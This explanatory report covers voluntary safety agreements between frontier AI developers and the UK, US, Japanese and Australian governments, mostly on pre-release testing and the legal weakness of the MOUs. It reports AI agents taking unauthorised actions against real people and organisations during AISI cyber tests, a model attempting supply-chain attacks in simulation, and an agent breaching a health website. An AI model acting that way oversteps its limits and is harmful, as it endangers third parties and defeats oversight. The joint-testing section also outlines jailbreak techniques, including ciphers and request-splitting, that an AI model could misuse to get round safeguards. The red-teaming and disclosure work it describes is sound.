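# Safety agreements between frontier AI developers and foreign governments

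## What these agreements are and where they came from

A safety agreement between a frontier AI developer and a foreign government is a written arrangement, usually voluntary, under which the company shares models, test results or expertise with another country's government. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The government's signatory is a ministry or a safety institute, which is a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a body that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The developer's home government, whose laws the developer must obey first, is not a party to the agreement but is usually involved in some way.

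Most countries have no frontier AI developer, but their hospitals, banks and ministries may depend on a frontier model, and the people who attack those hospitals and banks may use one too. To learn how dangerous the model is, a government in this position needs access to the model itself, the results of the developer's own tests, and the staff who understand both, all of which are inside a foreign company. The government can open a customer account, but then it sees only the finished product, and no earlier than the public does. A safety agreement is a way to ask for earlier and deeper access. A government that signs one is called a partner government.

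Company-government agreements are easy to confuse with two other kinds of arrangement. The first is a state-to-state agreement, in which two governments or their safety institutes promise to work together and no company signs. They can exchange methods, staff and findings, but an institute can share only what it has, and it may have agreed to keep a developer's secrets confidential. The second is a declaration or treaty among many countries. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their dedication to cooperation and dialogue on AI, but it did not provide for anyone to hand over a model. A treaty could go much further, but it would still bind states, which would have to impose the duty on companies through their own law. A government that wants its testers to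 have a model soon therefore has few parties to ask, chiefly the developer.

### What testers do with a model

Testers cannot tell what a frontier model is able to do by reading its code, so they give it tasks that stand in for the harms that worry them. If the worry is an intruder taking over a company's network, they build a copy of such a network, with known weaknesses, on machines cut off from the internet. They give the model a command line and a goal, and record how far it gets. Because the same model can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, they repeat the task, then compare the results with those of earlier models and human specialists. In biology and chemistry, where they cannot let anyone carry out the real task, they ask the model for the sort of troubleshooting advice that an expert would give at the laboratory bench, and experts grade the answers. Separately, they test the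 safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving help that the developer has trained it to refuse.

Doing this testing before release (pre-release access) lets the developer and the government act on the findings before attackers can use the model too. The developer can add a filter, retrain the model or hold it back, and the government can repair the weaknesses that the model is good at finding. Early testing matters even more if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers often keep adjusting a model until just before release, so the testers' report may describe a slightly different version from the one customers get. Testing again after release can address this, so it is a weak reason to skip the early test.

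To measure what a model can do, testers also need a version without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. If a commercial model refuses a tester's request for help with a nerve agent, the tester learns that the refusal works for that wording, but almost nothing about the model's underlying ability. Someone else may find a wording that gets through. American practice allows for testing without safeguards. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which leaves open how often they do not. A model that will answer anything is also more dangerous to keep, so a developer has good reason to give it only to institutes whose security it trusts. This alone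 would keep the number of governments with deep access small, even if every developer were willing to share.

Help from the developer's staff is the least visible part of access, and probably the easiest to underrate. A model's score depends on how testers set it up, including what tools it has, how long it may work and how they phrase the task. When it fails, engineers who have worked with it for months can often tell whether the cause is a real limit or a badly built test, which outsiders often cannot. They also know what the company has already tried, so a small institute doesn't have to spend half its testing time rediscovering it. This help makes the testers somewhat less independent, since they rely on the people whose product they are judging. A sensible institute accepts help with the set-up but chooses the tasks and draws the conclusions itself.

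### What an MOU is in law

These arrangements usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Diplomats have long used MOUs, and *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, a guidance note from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, explains in detail how to draft them. An MOU between governments expresses a political commitment but does not itself create legal rights or obligations. To distinguish an MOU from a treaty, Australian drafters write that participants "will" do things rather than that parties "shall" do them, and that the document "comes into effect" rather than "enters into force". Under the department's model text, either side may leave on six months' written notice, and the two settle any dispute by talking, without recourse to a court or tribunal.

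Britain does not publish its MOUs with other states or register them at the United Nations, according to the Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching treaties*, a guide for lawyers, and the papers may reach the National Archives only many years later. Ministries decide separately whether to publish an MOU with a company, but the public will fairly often find less than it would for a treaty.

These rules cover dealings between governments, and an AI company is not a government. It cannot sign a treaty, because treaties are agreements under international law between states or international organisations. Domestic law offers better comparisons for a company's memorandum of understanding.

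A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce. If Anthropic sold a ministry a year's use of a model under contract and then cut it off, the ministry could sue for its losses. Under an ordinary MOU, it could complain but not sue. A careful MOU may still contain a binding clause or two, typically on confidentiality, and the parties can sign a separate contract for anything else they want to make binding. A licence is permission from an authority to do what the law otherwise forbids, as when a medicines regulator allows a new drug onto the market. The applicant has to give the regulator its data and wait for a decision. A voluntary testing MOU does not make a model's release depend on government permission. A developer that releases its model without showing it to the partner government first has broken its word, but it has not broken a law or a contract.

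Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade advises that a document's legal status depends on what the participants intend. The document's label is a less reliable guide. Australian drafters reserve the word "agreement" for treaties, while American officials have announced "agreements" that they describe in the same announcement as memoranda of understanding.

Developers and governments sign these agreements, which no court will enforce, partly because they are quick to make. An MOU needs no legislation, and the two sides can rewrite it when the technology changes, which happens every few months. The developer can also learn things about weapons and hostile hackers that governments know and companies do not, and a company that has shown its models to officials can hope for calmer treatment when something goes wrong. The arrangement can last a long time, but only while both sides find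 it worth having. If their interests diverge, the partner government has no way to hold the developer to it.

### From Bletchley to the American agreements

Government testing of frontier models became an international promise at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met leaders of the main AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), Britain's record of the outcome as chair, reports that participants acknowledged that the most capable models should be tested both before and after deployment for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. In its press release, the UK government (2023) presented this as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge safety. Britain also launched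 its own safety institute at the summit.

The details favoured countries that had AI developers. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring external testing of models "developed within their countries". They planned to share the results with countries where the models would only be sold, when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement preserved those countries' responsibility to protect their own citizens but gave them no means of examining models themselves. Australia and Singapore both took part, and Bletchley mainly offered them the possibility of receiving results from other countries' tests, subject to those conditions.

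Around the time of the summit, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, nearly six months later, three of them had yet to give that access to the institute in Britain, the summit's host, according to Politico. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) repeated the report. There may be innocent explanations, such as a developer having nothing new to release in those months. But the chair's statement set no dates or terms of access, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a developer was slow or unwilling.

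The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a longer list of promises from a wider group. The UK government announced sixteen signatories to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China, a country that had not joined the testing statement at Bletchley. Each company promised to publish a safety framework naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Under the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies were to consider, "as appropriate", evaluations by outsiders such as their home governments. They were also to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", again including home governments. The signatories defined a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters.

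That definition gave the US government a special position with most of the leading developers. The Seoul wording did not bar a company from treating a foreign government as a trusted actor too, but it did not require this, so a foreign ministry that wanted the fuller information would have to negotiate for it with each company separately.

The United States was the first to announce formal terms for its own companies. On 29 August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST after an executive order by President Biden, announced separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two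 companies "in close collaboration with" its British partners, so a foreign institute already had a part in the work through a tie between the two governments. Although these agreements were between companies and their home government, they matter for foreign governments mainly because they turned a summit promise into an arrangement between one institute and one developer that included access before and after release.

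### How the US institute became CAISI

The American institute soon changed its name and much of its purpose. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and would concentrate on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems and, in the department's words, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Safety institutes abroad would thus share information with a body whose duties included resisting their own governments' rules, at least where Washington thought them excessive.

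On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. According to NIST, the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer still without an agreement, and that the administration was pressing it to submit its models for review.

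In the same month, an executive order gave the security agencies a larger role, directing them to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", the selected firms that get a model early. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

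Meanwhile, CAISI hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. By the autumn it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration was planning in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that politics will now influence the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money.

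The more immediate loss for foreign governments is that the center has stopped publishing its reports on how models perform, which Congress began asking about in August. A government that relied on those reports now has to ask Washington privately or run its own tests, which takes money as well as access. The center's budget is a poor guide to how much money is needed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the center's British counterpart receives.

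## Britain's memoranda with AI developers

Britain's institute was testing unreleased models a year before the government signed its first memorandum with a frontier developer. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024, according to its published timeline. In April it agreed with the new American institute to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year the two had published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

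In its research plans, DSIT also set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which will buy less each year if prices rise. So when ministers met the companies in 2025, they could already offer a team able to find faults that the companies had missed. They included a little of this existing practice in the memoranda, along with much else.

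### From Anthropic to OpenAI

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reported that the deal came with a new AI plan, under which the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

Most of the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about using AI to help people find government information and services online. The two sides also intend to explore work on science, supply chains and start-ups, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use its models to inform economic policy. Only one sentence deals with testing. The ministry and the company "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through Anthropic's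 partnership with AISI. The wording is firm, but it commits them only to continuing existing work, which the memorandum does not describe.

The public-service part led to work on GOV.UK, the government's website. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the site, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, signed next, on 16 June 2025. Canada signed its own memorandum with the company at the same time, as part of a wider set of agreements with Britain on innovation, defence and security, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Cohere's home government was therefore involved, unlike that of the American companies. The most definite promise in the UK government's *Memorandum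 of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is that Cohere will give researchers on two British fellowship programmes its latest models and expert support. On security, the two sides "will work together" to advance the science and standards, which "may include exploring research collaborations" with AISI. This falls well short of giving testers access to a model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a memorandum with Kyle on 21 July 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with a section on shared aims, chiefly that Britain should take an active part in developing AI as well as using it. Each of the other three sections begins with something the parties "will" do, then describes what this "may" include.

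| Section | What the parties "will" do | What this "may" include |
|---|---|---|
| Public services and business | Look for ways to use advanced models in government and the private sector | Projects in justice, defence and security, and education technology; skills workshops; public consultation |
| Infrastructure | Look for ways to deliver the infrastructure in the government's AI plan | OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, the areas that the government has picked for AI infrastructure; new research facilities |
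| Technical information exchange | Collaborate to understand models' capabilities and security risks, and to reduce the risks | A new programme for sharing technical information with AISI; joint safety research; work on safeguards |

Almost none of the commitments in the middle column could be broken, because the parties promise only to look for opportunities and to collaborate. A few meetings would arguably be enough. Everything that would give AISI something it did not already have is in the right-hand column. OpenAI does not commit to showing AISI a model before release, supplying one without safeguards, or telling the government when a model has caused harm. The memorandum ends by stating that it is voluntary and not legally binding, and that it does not affect binding agreements or future purchasing decisions. An outsider cannot tell from it whether OpenAI and the government also have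 a binding contract.

The two signatories described the information exchange differently on the day. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* announced that the initiative "will also see OpenAI share more technical information" with AISI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) listed this among its "non-binding commitments to explore". OpenAI's description is much closer to the text both had signed.

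### Google DeepMind and the later memoranda

The UK government published its agreement with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025. The agreement is only partly with a foreign company. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its British co-founder, Demis Hassabis, signed for it, but the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) names the other party as Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. British law applies to the London laboratory, but Google LLC, which gave the undertakings, has to obey American law first. DeepMind also commits to supporting the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology agreement between the two governments, partly through the work in the memorandum.

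The Google DeepMind memorandum has the strongest testing provision of the four texts. Joint research will go ahead "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models", and the clause is not qualified by "may". But the text does not define "priority", which could mean access before release, access before other governments, or just quicker answers from the engineers. Access on the day of a model's launch, ahead of academics, could arguably count too.

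The DeepMind memorandum also defines its limits more precisely than the others. It lasts 36 months, whereas the other three give no period. It creates no financial commitments, and taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for government contracts. Google still has a clear commercial interest in the agreement. DeepMind and Google Cloud, Google's computing business, will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, and DeepMind will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. British scientists get priority access to DeepMind's scientific tools, such as AlphaGenome.

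AISI signed its own research memorandum with DeepMind on the same day. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the two teams will share data and ideas and publish together. Their first topics are AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing something its developers did not intend. AISI describes the memorandum as adding to two years of cooperation that included model testing, so here too the testing came first.

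Ministers have since made the "AI opportunities" memorandum a fairly ordinary tool of industrial policy. They had already used this kind of agreement with a chipmaker, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025). In June 2026 they used it with a company that makes artificial voices, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026). That memorandum has the familiar closing clause and a short section on security, which covers studies of whether people can recognise an AI-generated voice. AISI can also work with companies without a ministerial memorandum. On 5 May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and its American counterpart announced an agreement with Microsoft the same day.

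### What joint testing produced in 2025

The published memoranda reveal little about what AISI's testers do with the companies. Two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025 are much more informative.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) dates the start of the joint work on biological misuse to May, two months before Altman signed the memorandum. AISI's task was to break the safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and could have individual defences switched off to examine the rest. OpenAI also disabled the system that would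 have banned their accounts.

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give an answer that its developer has forbidden, and a universal one works across a range of forbidden requests. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI re-engineered parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the filters. It also closed gaps that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation.

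OpenAI reports that by the end of testing, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. The testers could still defeat the whole system with sophisticated techniques, but they triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding. American testers separately found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers both institutes together, so a reader cannot tell which findings were British, and it gives no total number of findings. Anthropic says the institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens for attempts to get round the model's safeguards, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic supplied models at every level of protection, from none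 to full, so that the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against one layer of defence after another. It also gave them design documents, a record of known weaknesses and direct access to the scores that the classifiers gave each attempt.

According to Anthropic, the testers got past the filters with misleading instructions, with ciphers, and by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. They also built an automated system that turned weak attacks into strong ones, and found a universal jailbreak that exposed a fault in the design of the safeguards. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

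Almost all of this comes from the companies, which could choose what to publish. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but adds almost nothing about the findings. Neither company mentions delaying a release because of a test or refusing a request for access. Still, a company has no obvious reason to invent a dozen faults in its own product, and the repairs are specific enough to be believable. The testers had advantages that no criminal would have, so their success doesn't show that an outside attack would have been easy. It did give the developers a chance to repair the faults before an attacker found them.

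The published memoranda with the two companies do not mention prototypes, unprotected models or filter scores. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the two institutes, so unpublished working terms probably exist. If so, anyone who judges the British arrangement by the published memoranda will underestimate the access AISI gets and won't be able to tell when that access ends.

### Two years of test results

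For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly with officials and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, dated 18 December 2025, introduced the first public overview, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research since November 2023 on more than 30 models.

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, meaning those suited to someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best models completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. The length of the tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months.

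AISI states the models' biology scores relative to human scores. People with doctorates scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. AISI also found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as a group using only the internet.

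AISI also tests for abilities that a model would need to escape human control. On simplified tasks related to a model copying itself, such as obtaining computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The models still struggled with the later steps, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. For biological misuse, which developers defend against more heavily than almost anything else, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick to break one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours and a new attack to break those of a model released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse, and those on other companies' models, were often far easier to break. More capable models did not generally resist attack better, and differences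 in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them. This is encouraging for joint testing, since testers can show developers where that work is needed.

The report does not rank models or developers, and it does not name the two systems in its jailbreak comparison. A hospital choosing between the two could not use the report to find out which one can be jailbroken in 10 minutes. Withholding these details may be part of what AISI gives developers in exchange for access.

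Some of the figures were out of date within months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By July the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps.

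On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI cybersecurity challenge, AI agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what they could do if misused.

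AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had disclosed the incident itself, and similar incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry. Even so, a developer that wants to withhold unprotected models from smaller and poorer institutes now has a good example to cite, because this happened at one of the best-funded. None of the four memoranda specifies who is responsible for harm a model causes while a government is testing it.

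AISI ran its next test of this behaviour in a simulation, where another language model stood in for the outside world and no action could reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which took place before GPT-6 Astra's public release. The model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

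In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might lose early access to both companies' models. But from 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

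Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, all 12 runs would cost about $2,000. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Running the model is therefore a minor expense, and a government that obtained access without a team to build such tests would learn much less from it. AISI also finished testing only days before OpenAI launched the model, which left little time to act on anything it found.

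### The complaints about remit and investment

When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, critics objected that it was also narrowing the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that ministers no longer seemed to regard bias and discrimination as a priority. He argued that AI systems can amplify social prejudice and produce discriminatory outcomes, and that it was unclear who in government would deal with this if the renamed institute did not.

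The later record supports the complaint about bias. The Trends Report lists six areas of testing, from hacking to effects on society, and discrimination is not among them. AISI has still studied some social questions, namely political persuasion, fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. There is also a reasonable case for concentrating on dangerous capabilities, because testers need a company's cooperation to examine a model without its safeguards, while academics can look for bias in a finished product with an ordinary account. But the government has not given the job of testing for bias to anyone else, which weakens that argument.

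The other objection is that the memoranda tie safety to investment and sales. The press release on the OpenAI deal opened with data centres and regional growth and mentioned AISI later. The government already used OpenAI's models in several of its tools, and OpenAI counted Britain among its three largest markets for paid subscribers and developers. A minister who hopes a company will build data centres in Wales has some reason to avoid a public dispute with it over a safety test.

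Kyle's answer was that Britain could not get the benefits of AI without companies like OpenAI. He argued that bringing more of their work to the country would give it "agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward". The Anthropic memorandum follows similar reasoning, since its parties are to reduce the risks of AI in order "to enable the significant AI opportunities". The argument has some merit, because a company will find it harder to ignore a country where it has offices, customers and plans to build than one that only sends requests. The clauses separating the memoranda from government purchasing also offer some protection, though they cover the award of contracts and not ministers' willingness to criticise.

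AISI's 2026 publications are better evidence than either side had at the time. The institute reported that Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unauthorised actions in AISI's own failed test, and that GPT-6 Astra attempted more unauthorised attacks than earlier models. AISI published these findings even though both developers had signed memoranda that contained many plans for investment and public services.

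## The agreements with Japan, Australia and Singapore

Britain had a working team of testers before its ministers signed any agreement with a frontier developer. Japan, Australia and Singapore had younger institutes when they approached the same companies, and no comparable public record of finding faults in unreleased models. All three have signed agreements with Anthropic, and Australia and Singapore have also signed with Microsoft. The terms they obtained are a fair guide to what a government with less to offer can expect.

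### Japan's exchange of methods

Dario Amodei signed a Memorandum of Cooperation, equivalent to an MOU, with Japan's AI Safety Institute on 29 October 2025. It is the narrowest of these agreements. According to the institute's short bilingual notice of the signing, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two sides will exchange information and good practice on "methods for companies to evaluate" the capabilities, limitations and risks of their models, and will keep discussing where the technology is heading. The notice does not mention model access, joint testing or incident reporting.

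In this arrangement the company runs the evaluations and the institute learns its methods. This is useful because developers usually publish a safety report with a new model. An official who knows how the developer chose the tasks, how many attempts it allowed and what score would have worried it can tell whether the report is careful, but still has to trust that the scores are accurate.

The English and Japanese versions of the notice differ slightly on the goal of the exchange. In the English version, the parties will explore "internationally applicable tools and benchmarks" (benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models). The Japanese version uses *kyōtsū kijun*, which can mean either common criteria for measuring something or common standards that products must meet. Perhaps the translator picked a near equivalent. If the institute did mean standards, it was hoping for more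 than an exchange of test methods.

Anthropic signed the memorandum in the week it opened its Tokyo office, its first in the Asia-Pacific region, where its annualised revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. It announced the signing and the opening together, along with Amodei's meeting with Prime Minister Takaichi and a list of large Japanese customers. The memorandum seems to have no commercial terms. Its published summary has nothing on data centres, start-ups or public services, which fill most of the British memoranda, and the Japanese signatory was a safety institute, which has no investment targets to meet.

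### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Australia's memorandum is much broader. Amodei and Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and for science, signed it in Canberra on 1 April 2026, and the Australian Government (2026) published the full text. It has five numbered parts, one of which deals with safety.

The first part mostly states shared hopes for AI. In it, Anthropic promises to respect the country's laws and values to keep its "social licence for investment", meaning the public's acceptance of a company's presence. The second part, on frontier AI and safety, provides for technical exchanges with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic will also explore expanding in Australia and working with universities there, including on safety research.

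Under the third part, the two sides will use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its Claude models, to study AI's effects on the economy, particularly in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and finance. Anthropic also acknowledges that Australia needs more energy, and the company will align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres. The fourth part is headed "Promoting supply chain security", but its only item is about forecasting how much infrastructure frontier AI will need in Australia and the wider region. The last part covers start-ups, training, researchers' access to Anthropic's infrastructure, and the use of AI in the public service.

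The safety clause, 2.1, takes its verb from an earlier line, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts". Its purpose is to promote "a shared understanding" of capabilities, opportunities and risks. On data centres, Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with expectations that the government has already published. An official could check whether a data centre meets those expectations, but it would be much harder to show that Anthropic had failed to exchange technical views.

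In its announcement, dated 31 March in the United States, Anthropic (2026) described the safety work more broadly than the signed text does. It called the commitment to work with Australia's institute "central to the MOU" and said it would share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The signed text does not mention evaluations, although the word "collaborations" could cover them. In Ayres's ministerial statement, the Australian Government kept closer to the text, referring to Anthropic's intent to support local researchers and to work with the institute on understanding advanced capabilities.

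*'Better world'*, a report by Wong and Shteyman for the news agency AAP, repeated the company's version, listing safety and security evaluations among the things Anthropic would do under the agreement. In Britain, the government had described OpenAI's commitment more firmly than OpenAI did, so either side can exaggerate. Anthropic may well have been describing what it planned to do, since the memorandum allows the parties to make separate arrangements for particular work. But the memorandum doesn't mention joint evaluations, so Australian officials won't be able to cite it if the company's plans change.

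The parties end the memorandum by declaring it a statement of intent without legal effect. It gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The government remains free to deal with other companies in the same way, and neither side commits to any future arrangement.

The reference to regulation improves on the British texts, whose protections concern government purchasing. Australia can impose a rule on Anthropic, or refuse it a permit, without going back on anything it signed. This soon became relevant to the whole industry, when the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator in November 2026 after an OpenAI agent had breached a government health website, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The text has no end date and, unlike the foreign ministry's model for MOUs between governments,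 no notice period, so either party could stop cooperating at any time.

On the day of the signing, Anthropic also announced A$3 million in prepaid use of its models for four Australian research institutions. The Australian National University, for example, will use some of these credits to analyse genetic sequences from people with rare diseases. The credits are for medical research and computing education, so they do not directly help the government test models.

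Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, objected that Australia would have to bring in other companies, such as Google and OpenAI. Checking that Anthropic's models were safe would not be enough, he told Wong and Shteyman. The OpenAI breach two months later bore out this point. Walsh also wanted the government to fund AI substantially instead of relying on a memorandum with no legal force. He is right about the funding, but a well-funded institute would still have to ask a foreign company for the model.

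### Microsoft's longer safety clauses

Three weeks after the Anthropic signing, Australia signed with Microsoft. The text, published on 23 April (Australian Government, 2026), has much the same closing terms as the Anthropic agreement, but its four clauses on safety and security are more specific. Microsoft "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" with institutions including Australia's AI Safety Institute. The exchanges include frontier governance frameworks (the rules a company uses to decide how to handle a dangerous model) and methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities.

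Microsoft also intends to work with the institute on the effects of relying too heavily on chatbots or becoming emotionally dependent on them, especially among young users. This is a sensible subject for a new institute because researchers can study a companion chatbot without needing a version that has its safeguards removed, and Microsoft can contribute what it knows about how people use its products. The agreement also continues existing work on cyber defence with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

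Microsoft does not promise to show anyone an unreleased model. It is also unclear how much of the company the promises cover. The head of Microsoft's Australian and New Zealand business signed for Microsoft, whereas Amodei signed for Anthropic as its chief executive. Under the closing terms, Microsoft's signatory "may work with Microsoft Corporation", the American parent, where appropriate. If the Australian institute wanted a model from Microsoft's laboratories, it would apparently have to ask the parent, which did not sign.

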